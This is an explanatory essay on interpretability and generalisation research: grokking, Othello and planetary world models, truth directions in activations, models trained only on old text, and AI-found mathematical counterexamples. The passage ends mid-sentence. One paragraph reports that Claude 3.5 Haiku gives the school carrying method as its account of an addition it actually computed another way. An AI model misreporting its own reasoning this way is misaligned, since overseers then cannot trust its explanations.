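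Researchers can train a probe, a separate classifier, to read a fact from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, that doesn't show that the network uses the fact. A more complicated probe may also work out the fact for itself from traces of the input, a concern that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises about early research on the board game Othello. Researchers can partly rule this out by training the same probe on an untrained network and comparing the results.

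An intervention tests whether the model uses the fact. Researchers change the activations so that they represent a different fact, let the network finish its calculation, and check whether the output changes as the new fact implies. If it does, the representation affects the output, which no probe can establish. (The network may still have other ways of reaching the same output.)

### Addition on a circle

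In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on arithmetic in which only the remainder counts, as on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. They trained each network on some of the possible problems and tested it on the rest. Each number was a separate symbol, so its digits gave no clues. In one experiment, a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps, but took almost a million steps to do as well on the other half. Tests before about step 100,000 would have suggested that it had only memorised its training examples.

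Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes once it generalises. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. It learned to place the numbers around a circle and add them by rotation.

The method is easier to follow with a modulus of 7. Take 5 + 4, which is 9, or 2 after subtracting 7. Each number $n$ gets the angle $n \times 360°/7$, so 5 is at 257° and 4 is at 206°. Together they make 463°, which is one full turn plus 103°, the angle of 2. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them with a school formula, where $w$ is 360°/7:

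$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

For 5 + 4 this gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43), or about −0.22, which is the cosine of 103°. A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer $c$ by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$:

| Possible answer | Score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 |

With a modulus of 113, the numbers next to the right answer would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's 1 to be useful. The network therefore uses five circles at once, each with a different step between consecutive numbers, and only the right answer scores 1 on all five. On one circle, consecutive numbers are almost opposite each other, so the right answer's neighbours score −0.97.

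Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network's computations. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse, while keeping only those five cut the loss by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in one layer with the formulas they had inferred, and accuracy didn't change.

The researchers found that the general method develops long before test accuracy improves. For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorises. Over the next 8,000, it builds the circular method but still relies on what it has memorised, so its test accuracy stays low. Test accuracy jumps only afterwards, when the network sheds the memorised answers. They attribute this to weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters during training. The general method needs smaller parameters than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it even after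 the training loss is almost zero.

These networks never generalised without weight decay or something similar, so the prediction loss alone wasn't enough. But Power and colleagues found that their division network did generalise without weight decay. They suggest that training on small random batches can also help, because the randomness may steer a network towards solutions that generalise.

Networks don't always find a general method. With the formula $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, Power and colleagues' networks only memorised, even when they trained on 95% of the table. Networks can learn a general method for multiplication, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that a network does so by turning it into addition. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵. To multiply 4 by 5, the network can add the exponents to get 9, subtract 6 because the powers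 repeat every six steps, and look up 3³, which is 6, the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. Earlier researchers thought the network's method was messy because they analysed it with mathematical tools suited to addition.

These networks were trained with the cross-entropy loss on only the answer, not on every token of the equation. They also trained on the same error-free examples thousands of times, whereas a language model trains on most web pages only a few times, mixed in with pages that contradict them. The experiments show that training to predict an answer can produce a general method from an incomplete set of examples, but not how often this happens with web text.

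### The Othello board

The best-known example from pure next-token training is a model trained on Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was written as a list of squares, such as "C5, D6, E3". The training text contained no boards, rules or disc colours.

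On new games, the model's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. The researchers then trained another model without any of the games that began with one particular move out of the four possible openings. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so it can't have memorised the games.

A two-layer probe could tell from the activations whether a square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26% on an untrained network, so its accuracy on the trained one can't come from the probe alone. The researchers then edited the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. After the edit, the model's predictions contained an average of 0.12 mistakes about which moves were legal on the altered board, compared with the 2.68 expected if the model had ignored the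 edit. The edits worked just as well for boards that can't occur in a real game, where the model had no past examples to imitate.

Linear probes did badly in this study, with error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was because the model records discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. This makes it easier to find legal moves. A linear probe that used these categories classified 99.6% of squares correctly. The researchers could also flip a disc in the model's record of the board by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations, which was simpler than the earlier method and worked slightly better. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report that seven language models trained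 on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, also learned the layout of the board.

The Othello result is good evidence against the view that a model trained only on sequences can learn nothing about what lies behind them. But it is a limited answer to Bender and Koller, because a list of Othello moves determines the board, while web text is a much less complete record of the world. The moves were also random, so there was no popular move for the model to prefer. The experiment supports Sutskever's claim that prediction can recover the process behind a text, but it doesn't test what happens when most of the text is wrong.

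### Good predictions without the general rule

The Othello result depends on the training games. Li and colleagues also trained a model on about 112,000 games from human championships, and its top choice was illegal 5% of the time. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes another weakness that earlier researchers found in this model. When two openings lead to the same board, the model may predict a move after one but not the other. Replacing even a few of its moves with other legal ones makes it produce mostly invalid games. This suggests that it relies partly on which moves usually follow each other in expert play.

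Human writing is more like championship games than random ones, because people repeat familiar patterns and avoid most of what the rules allow. But the championship set had less than a hundredth as many games as the random one. Training on equal numbers of each would show whether the familiar patterns or the shortage of games caused the problem.

Even the model trained on random games may represent the board less completely than the probes' accuracy suggests. If a probe is right about 99.6% of squares and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 squares right only 77% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that in the second half of a game, the model often computes the legal moves before it has computed the whole board, perhaps because simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained Othello models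 further to write out the board. When the models got the board wrong, their incorrect board often still allowed the same legal moves as the real one. Distinguishing two boards that allow the same next moves does not lower the prediction loss at that move.

Vafa and colleagues' main experiment was about planets. They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position of each planet, written as tokens. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems it had never seen. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

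$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The researchers trained the model further on examples of this force, and then searched for the formula that best described its answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance at all. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law.

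The test is demanding, because a model can predict orbits without calculating forces. Kepler could predict them from their elliptical shape decades before Newton explained them, and a model can lower its loss in the same way. The result counts against Sutskever's argument for the same reason. This model predicted extremely well, but what it had learned was of little use for a closely related question about the same planets.

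In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) think the model's design was partly to blame. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours and did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and varied how many past positions the model could use. With 100 positions, a linear probe could recover the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly from the activations, but the force less well. With two, it recovered the force better than the shape.

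That makes sense, because two positions aren't enough to fit an ellipse. The next position is roughly

$$r_{t+1}\approx 2r_t-r_{t-1}+a\,\Delta t^2$$

where $a$ is the planet's acceleration and $\Delta t$ is the time between observations. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, so the only other thing the model needs is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. Liu and colleagues had in effect removed every other way of solving the problem. The model that saw 100 positions predicted *more* accurately, so a lower prediction loss went with Kepler's method, not Newton's. Their evidence comes from probes alone, and the problem was easier than the original because every sun had the same mass. They also trained their models to minimise the squared error in position, not to predict tokens. The study shows that a transformer can represent Newtonian force, but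 not that next-token training would lead it to.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

Language models appear to add numbers by combining many partial rules rather than following a single method. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traces how several pre-trained models, including Llama 3 and GPT-J, do simple sums. The researchers found neurons that each respond to a particular pattern, such as a number in a certain range, and raise the probability of answers that fit it. For 47 + 35, one neuron might boost answers between 75 and 90 and another might boost answers ending in 2, so 82 would get the most support overall. They call this a "bag of heuristics". Vafa and colleagues cite the finding, along with similar evidence from Othello, to support their own.

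Unlike a memorised table, a bag of heuristics can answer sums that the training text never contained, but it is not general addition and may fail wherever too few of its rules apply. Such failures could explain why GPT-J's accuracy differed so much between numbers as similar as 23 and 24. Using these heuristics is also a version of Chollet's template reuse, with much smaller templates than he seems to have in mind.

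Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar but tidier result in the company's own Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates the size of the answer, while another computes that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the school method of carrying the one, which is the common explanation in its training text but not the calculation it used.

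In the same study, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model first activated features for Texas, then features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This intervention shows that the model combined two facts without writing down the step between them. Some of the support for "Austin" also came directly from "Dallas", so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route. The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The model had also been through post-training, so the study can't show that pre-training alone produced these steps.

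*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a base model can stop using a general method and then resume it during pre-training. The study tested copies of OLMo 3 saved at different points in pre-training. In one test, the prompt contained three solved sums whose answers happened to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. Continuing the pattern gives 4, and subtracting gives 8. The 32-billion-parameter model got 81% of such questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none after 2.19 trillion, and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its prediction loss and its scores on ordinary tests hardly changed over that period.

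Wen and colleagues found similar swings in several other tests, including one of whether a model could name a hidden city after further training on distances, as in Treutlein and colleagues' experiment. They suggest that general methods and shallow habits compete for space in the network, and that the latest training text may determine which the model uses. They didn't trace this competition inside the network, so the explanation is a conjecture. But the swings mean that a model can fail a test of an ability it had shortly before, with barely any change in its prediction loss. Larger models were more likely to use the general method, though they had the same swings on harder tasks.

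### Is there a direction for truth?

A model could have a general method for arithmetic and still be unable to tell true claims from popular ones. Researchers have looked for this distinction by training probes to separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark did this in LLaMA-2 models with simple statements, such as which country a city is in. They found a weighted sum of the activations, called a direction, that tends to be high for true statements and low for false ones. The same direction also helped separate true from false statements on other subjects. Shifting the activations along it could make a model treat a false statement as true, or a true one as false.

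They also checked whether the direction only measured how probable the text was. A probe trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did poorly at telling true statements from false ones, especially when the statements contained "not". So the direction doesn't just measure how probable the text is, but it could still track what most people believe, since a statement like "Paris is in France" is both true and widely believed.

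Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, explain how next-token training could produce a direction that encodes whether a statement is true. They suppose that false statements tend to appear near other false statements. If a page has just claimed that the Moon landings were faked, its next claim is more likely to be false, so a model can lower its loss by tracking whether the page has been accurate so far.

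To test this, they trained a small transformer on sequences that each contained two facts, such as the capital of one country and the nationality of one politician. With probability $\rho$, both were correct. Otherwise, both were random. If there are many possible wrong answers, a model that can tell which kind of sequence it is reading saves this many bits on the second fact:

$$H(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

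The saving is one bit when half the sequences are correct, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, the network learned to separate true sequences from false ones. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training examples, and the separation appeared after about 7,500.

The network compares its memorised answer with the answer just given in the text. When the two match, parts of the activations cancel out, leaving smaller values. A standard rescaling step then makes the network more confident in its memorised answer for the next fact. The researchers found related behaviour in Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text. The correct answer to a question was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones, and pushing the activations towards "true" raised the probability again.

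Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. It comes from a collection of news articles in which annotators had labelled each event as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether the article says an event happened. In an accurate report that a minister did not resign, the resignation counts as false. The data therefore show that events reported not to have happened cluster in the same articles, but not that mistaken claims do.

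A more basic problem is that Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments can't show whether this direction separates truth from popularity. They acknowledge that their "true" answer is the one that appears most often with its subject. The false answers are random, like the scattered errors in Krestnikov's main experiment. If the false answers were consistent instead, a network could still predict text better by identifying which of the two sets of answers a page used, but nothing in the loss would indicate which set was true.

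Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) raise a related objection in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*. Some methods look for truth without labels, by searching for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite values. Many features besides truth have this property. If Alice believes a statement, she presumably rejects its negation, so the direction could represent Alice's beliefs instead. The researchers proved that the search could settle on any feature with this pattern. When they added a character's opinion to the prompts, the method often found that opinion instead of the right answer. Probes trained on labelled statements, like Marks and Tegmark's, avoid this version of the problem. But if every true statement in the training set is also widely believed, the probe could learn to detect either truth or popular belief.

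*Social Priors* (2026) describes a truth direction that follows the training text. The researchers found it in the model Qwen3-32B using only statements about cities and Spanish translations, along with their negations. They then applied it, unchanged, to versions of the model that had received extra training on rival accounts of the world. On ordinary statements, it still ranked a random true statement above a random false one at least 94% of the time. Negating a claim that a version had learned from its extra training moved the claim towards "false", while negating a claim from a rival account moved it towards "true". The direction therefore marked each version's own account as the true one. Such a direction is useful for detecting when a model contradicts what it has learned, but it won't correct errors in the training text.

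Others doubt there is one reliable direction. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested 16 models and found that common probes don't transfer reliably to new kinds of statement, and sometimes do worse than asking the model. They also found a separate signal for statements that are neither true nor false, which a probe with only two categories would miss.

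### Separating "true" from "widely believed"

To find out whether a direction tracks truth or popularity, researchers need statements on which the two disagree. Take the imagined corpus in which Sydney outnumbers Canberra, and suppose that nearly all its pages are right about France:

| Capital named | A truth direction gives | A popularity direction gives |
|---|---|---|
| France: Paris | High | High |
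| France: Lyon | Low | Low |
| Australia: Canberra | High | Low |
| Australia: Sydney | Low | High |

Most tests use statements like those about France, for which both directions give the same result. A convincing test would train the probe on some subjects and test it on others where the popular answer is wrong. Researchers would have to count how often each answer appears in the training text, since a belief that is common among people may be rare in print. They would also have to control for pages that mention a misconception to correct it, because a model could learn the phrase "a common myth" without working anything out. They should use a base model and check by intervention that the direction affects the model's answers.

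The closest test so far is in *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether a model that names Sydney as Australia's capital internally represents that answer as wrong. The researchers tested 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. On questions designed around misconceptions, probes of the models' activations detected wrong answers far better than asking the model whether its answer was true or checking how much its answers varied, both of which rely on its output. On ordinary questions, the probes had no advantage. Erasing the relevant part of the activations reduced detection to chance. Pushing the activations along the direction the researchers had found changed the rate of false answers by 9.1 percentage points across six models.

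So a model can repeat a misconception while its activations contain information that would help identify the mistake. This partly supports Sutskever's suggestion that a base model might write "Sydney" even though it could identify Canberra as the capital. But the probes were trained on labels that people supplied, and most of the training text about a misconception isn't necessarily wrong. For many well-known myths, the web may contain more corrections than sincere statements of the myth.

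Wen and colleagues tested nearly the same question through the behaviour of base models. Each prompt gave correctly labelled examples of obvious truths and falsehoods, followed by a common misconception or a surprising truth to judge, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. The models' ability to tell what is true from what sounds true rose and fell sharply during pre-training. At some points they could do it fairly well, which is hard to explain if they only learn what sounds right. But Wen and colleagues didn't count how often each claim appeared in the training text either.

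No published study appears to have met all of these conditions. Krestnikov's artificial corpora would be a good place to start, because they fix how often each answer appears. Someone could train a probe on problems where the correct solution is more common than a consistent error, then test it on problems where the error is more common.

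## Models trained only on old text

To show that a model has worked out something new, researchers have to rule out that it read the answer somewhere. This is very hard with web text, because reworded copies get past the usual filters. A cleaner method is to train a model from scratch on text written before a certain date, then test it on what people discovered later. For example, a model trained only on text printed by 1890 can't have copied a discovery made in 1905.

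Telling a current chatbot to pretend that it is an earlier year, such as 1890, doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge has only a causal connection to the question, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). Several groups have therefore trained models only on old text. These models resemble the model of 1633 that Felin and Holweg imagined, but with later dates. Most are trained on English text, but *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes one trained on Classical Chinese.

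### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the most ambitious version of this experiment in February 2026. He would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with the full range of human mental abilities.)

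General relativity explains gravity as a curvature of space and time. Much of what Einstein needed already existed in 1911. He had published special relativity in 1905, Ricci and Levi-Civita had worked out the mathematics of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. No text contained the theory that connects them, so a model can pass Hassabis's test only by reaching a correct answer that its training text does not state.

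The theory also makes numerical predictions, which are easier to grade than explanations. In 1911, Einstein calculated how far the Sun bends starlight that grazes its edge. His finished theory gives twice that angle:

$$\delta_{1911}=\frac{2GM}{c^2R}\approx 0.87''\qquad\qquad \delta_{1915}=\frac{4GM}{c^2R}\approx 1.75''$$

Here $M$ and $R$ are the Sun's mass and radius, $G$ is the gravitational constant and $c$ is the speed of light. A model would give the smaller angle if it repeated its corpus and the larger if it had found general relativity. Because a model might double the angle by luck, it should also have to derive Mercury's extra precession of 43 arcseconds per century from the same equations.

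The experiments so far are much more modest.

### Python for a model from 1930

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases. The researchers also trained a twin on modern web text, with the same design and the same amount of computing. The twin did better on standard tests, but its lead shrank by about half when they removed questions that would make no sense in 1930. The two models performed similarly on language understanding and numeracy.

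Python did not exist in 1930, so the researchers used it to test whether models trained on old text can learn something new from examples. They took short exercises from the HumanEval test and put a few other Python functions in the prompt. A model solved an exercise if at least one of its 100 attempts was correct. This rule is generous, since a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would solve the exercise 63% of the time.

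Models trained on web text, which includes code, did far better than the old-text models. The old-text models improved slowly but steadily with more training compute, but all their correct solutions were either one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to the examples.

The most interesting solution involved a cipher. The prompt contained a function that moves each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and talkie had to write the function that decodes the result. If the letters a to z have the numbers 0 to 25, the two functions are

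$$\text{encode}(n)=(n+5)\bmod 26,\qquad \text{decode}(n)=(n-5)\bmod 26$$

where "mod 26" means the remainder after dividing by 26. The letter y is 24, which becomes 29 and then 3, or d. Decoding takes 3 to −2, which wraps round to 24, or y again. Talkie copied the encoding line and changed one plus sign to a minus.

Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but the line in the prompt contains only three plus or minus signs. A model that copied the line and flipped one sign at random would be right a third of the time, and would almost certainly succeed within 100 attempts. The researchers don't report how often talkie made the correct change or the wrong ones. Even if its success wasn't due to chance, books from before 1931 explain that subtraction undoes addition and that deciphering undoes enciphering, so talkie would have applied a familiar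 idea in an unfamiliar notation. That is a real but small step beyond its training text, and Chollet could reasonably call it reuse of a template that the prompt supplied.

A developer later trained talkie further on 100,000 recorded runs of a modern coding agent. According to Hugging Face's *talkie-1930-coder*, the resulting model fixed about 20 of 446 real software problems (4.48%). This shows that a model first trained on old prose can learn some modern programming from later examples. It isn't evidence that a model can invent what it hasn't read, because talkie's knowledge of programming came almost entirely from those runs.

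### Physics before 1900

Michael Hla (2026) tried something closer to Hassabis's test in a project called *Machina Mirabilis*. Hla trained GPT-1900, a 3.3-billion-parameter model, on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, then asked it to explain the experiments behind quantum theory and relativity.

One famous result of this kind is Philipp Lenard's 1902 finding that when light knocks electrons out of a metal, brighter light frees more electrons but doesn't give each one more energy. This is hard to explain if light is a wave, because a stronger wave should push each electron harder. In 1905, Einstein explained it by proposing that light delivers its energy in packets whose size depends on the light's colour.

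After pre-training alone, GPT-1900 favoured the classical ideas of its corpus. Felin and Holweg would have predicted this, but so would someone who thought the model capable of much more. A physicist writing in 1895 would have given a classical explanation, so a model that predicts old text well should give one too, even if it could work out something better.

Hla then trained the model further, using modern models as its teacher and judge. Its answers showed glimpses of the newer ideas, but Hla suspects most of these are plausible wording rather than understanding.

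The judge makes these glimpses hard to interpret, because a judge that knows the right answer can pass it on without ever stating it. Suppose that one in a thousand of a model's explanations happens to describe light as coming in packets. That could easily happen without any insight, since Newton thought light was made of particles and many old books discuss the idea. In the standard form of post-training, the reward $r$ multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, before rescaling. If the judge's preference for packets is worth $r/\beta=7$, their share of the explanations becomes

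$$\frac{0.001\,e^{7}}{0.001\,e^{7}+0.999}\approx 0.52$$

The model now mentions packets half the time, but it was the judge that recognised which of the model's thousand ideas was the good one, and recognising that was Einstein's achievement.

A modern model can pass on knowledge more directly by writing the answers that an old-text model is trained on. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, note that the instruction-tuned version of GPT-1900 learned from answers that modern models wrote freely. In the instruction training for their own model, TypewriterLM, every answer could use only words from a passage written before 1914, plus common function words such as "the" and "this". Modern models still wrote some of the questions and helped choose which examples to keep. In a comparison judged by another language model, one version of TypewriterLM won 46.5% of the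 time against GPT-1900, so the restriction didn't weaken it much.

Hla has also released a sister model trained on about 40 billion tokens from before 1905. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-1905*, its training text covers Max Planck's early work but not special relativity or the photon. It would have less to work out than GPT-1900, because Planck had already proposed in 1900 that matter absorbs and emits energy in fixed amounts.

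### Small models and bad scans

If one of these models fails to discover relativity, the simplest explanation is that it isn't very capable. Luo and colleagues tested several of them on difficult school science questions and on historical events from before each model's cutoff:

| Model | Training text ends | Parameters | School science | Earlier events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 23.9% | 5.6% |
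| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 27.9% | 6.2% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 35.6% | 34.5% |

The science scores are for base models, and the event scores are for versions that can answer questions. Most of the science questions have four options, so GPT-1900's score is no better than guessing. Qwen3-4B, a modern base model only slightly larger, scored 51.6%. We can therefore learn very little about next-token pre-training in general from GPT-1900's failure to reinvent quantum theory.

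Poor transcription is part of the problem. All of this text was printed on paper, and the usual scanning software makes many mistakes. In one passage from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, talkie's corpus has "^he people" for "the people", along with worse errors. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on raw scans learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Scanning errors probably do more harm than random noise because they occur within the sentences that a model has to learn from. Newer software based on language models transcribes the pages more accurately, but the researchers found that it sometimes inserts modern facts.

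Some of the apparent weakness comes from the tests. Luo and colleagues rewrote a set of questions about everyday situations in the style of the 1800s. Talkie scored 52% on these, about the same as on the modern versions, while Qwen3-4B fell from 66% to 54%. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, tested models on 866 questions drawn from texts of 1831 to 1930, by comparing the probability of a real answer with those of wrong or anachronistic ones. Talkie's base model filled gaps in the texts correctly 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for its web-trained twin. (Commercial models still did better when each model had to write its own answer.)

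A base model may also fail a test simply because it doesn't respond to questions with answers. Talkie's base model recalled only 2.9% of the earlier events in Luo and colleagues' test, compared with 34.5% after post-training. Post-training included conversations with Anthropic's Claude, which could have taught it some history. But Underwood and colleagues found that talkie's score on knowledge and reasoning questions fell from 44% to 25% after post-training when they scored it by comparing probabilities. So post-training probably taught talkie to answer questions rather than teaching it the facts.

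The language of the corpus matters too. Einstein and Planck published in German, and Ricci and Levi-Civita presented their mathematics in French. An English corpus that ended in 1911 would leave out much of what Einstein read, so a model trained on it would face a harder problem than he did.

A larger model's failure would be more informative. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues said they hoped to release a model comparable to GPT-3 that summer. They estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model that matches the original ChatGPT. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still described the 13-billion-parameter talkie as one of the largest models of its kind.

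### Later knowledge in old text

If a model succeeded, we would first need to check that its corpus was as old as it seemed. Levine and colleagues built a filter to remove documents with signs of a later date, but talkie's answers can still include Franklin Roosevelt's presidency in 1936 and laws from his New Deal. They also include some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such information can enter the corpus through a book with the wrong date in a library catalogue, or through a modern introduction to an old book.

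Luo and colleagues measured this leakage with questions about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. The strict score required the right year and correct information that wasn't in the question, while the relaxed score required only the information. For events after the models' training cutoffs, TypewriterLM scored at most 0.1% on the strict measure and 0.6% on the relaxed one, and Talkie scored 0% and 0.9%.

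These low figures may understate the leakage, because a model can have read about an event without being able to recall it. The version of TypewriterLM that scored 0.1% got about one later event right under the strict rule, but it recalled only 6.2% of the events from before its cutoff. If later events were equally easy to recall, one correct answer would suggest that about 16 of them were in the training text. The true number could be higher, since a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents than an earlier one. Talkie scored zero under the strict rule even though Levine and colleagues had already found several leaks, so the test can miss them.

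Both groups also measured how poorly the models predicted descriptions of events, using the average number of bits needed to encode each byte. Levine and colleagues found that this number rose in talkie for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. It also rose in TypewriterLM around its cutoff, but stayed fairly flat in a modern Llama model. This is good evidence that most of the later text is missing from the training data. But an average over many events can't rule out a few leaked documents, which might be enough to spoil a test of discovery. In TypewriterLM's corpus of 54 billion tokens, a leak of 0.001% would be about 540,000 tokens, or roughly five books, which would be plenty to learn from if they were about relativity.

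Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the dates in library records. The recorded date for a journal or other series can be the year the series began, so later volumes passed the filter. This is especially worrying for Hassabis's test, because a 1920 volume of a physics journal founded in 1850 could also get through.

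Leaks and modern judges are also a bigger problem together than separately. A few leaked pages on relativity might leave only a faint trace in a model, too weak for it to produce the theory when asked. If a judge then rewarded every answer that came slightly closer to Einstein's, later training could strengthen that trace until the model produced the theory and seemed to have discovered it.

### Testing without a judge

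Cunningham's suggestion about astronomical records points to a better test than asking a base model about light. Researchers could give the model the opening of a laboratory notebook from 1902, with a description of Lenard's apparatus and a few of his measurements. They could then compare the probabilities of two continuations, one with the energies that Lenard found and one with the energies that wave theory predicts. This test needs no post-training or judge. It also prompts the model to predict what would happen in the experiment rather than what a physicist of the time would have said about it.

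Researchers could measure the effect of leakage by training a second copy of the model with a known number of later physics books added, such as five. If the five books barely changed the model's predictions, a leak of that size could not explain a success by the first model. If the predictions changed a lot, the researchers would need a much cleaner corpus before they could credit any model with a discovery.

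If a model passed such a test, that would be strong evidence that pre-training alone can take a model beyond every view in its training text. Passing Hassabis's own test would show less about pre-training, because he asks what an AI system can do, and that system could have learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

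## New results in mathematics and the role of later training

Testing a model on an unsolved mathematical problem, like testing it on events after a cutoff date, ensures that the answer is not in its training text, but the model can still train on everything written up to the present. In 2026, models solved hundreds of such problems. The most informative results were those that contradicted what most mathematicians expected, because in those cases the training text favoured the wrong answer.

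### Points one unit apart

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. The number 65 equals 1² + 8² and also 4² + 7², so each point well inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. If neighbouring points are 1/√65 apart, those 16 are one unit away, which gives nearly $8n$ pairs. Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways give more pairs, up to

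$$n^{1+C/\log\log n}$$

for some constant $C$. The fraction in the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, and Erdős conjectured that this must happen with any arrangement. For 80 years most mathematicians assumed he was right, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had proved him wrong. For infinitely many values of $n$, there are arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. The model's proof gave no value for $\delta$, but the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin showed that 0.014 works.

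Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form $a+bi$ where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems that produce many more differences of length one. It used infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory to show that suitable systems exist. Number theorists knew these tools well but were very surprised that they applied to points in a plane.

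Small examples would have supported Erdős, so nobody could have noticed the error by drawing arrangements and counting. If $C$ were 1, and we ignore constant factors, $n^{1.014}$ would overtake his formula only when $n$ had about 4.6 × 10³⁰ digits.

Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. People seem to have guided the model very little. OpenAI had tested it on a collection of Erdős's problems, and says it did not train the model specifically for mathematics or build a search procedure around it. According to *OpenAI Produces a Counterexample to the Erdos Conjecture* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the paper containing the proof has no human co-authors, although Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the result.

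### A map that is reversible only nearby

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of complex numbers into another using only polynomials. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space near each point. If it is never zero, the map is reversible near each point, so nearby inputs give different outputs. The conjecture was that such a map must also be reversible as a whole, so no two inputs could share an output.

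In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Fable 5, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports. Terence Tao gives it in full on his blog, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The map sends $(x,y,z)$ to the three numbers

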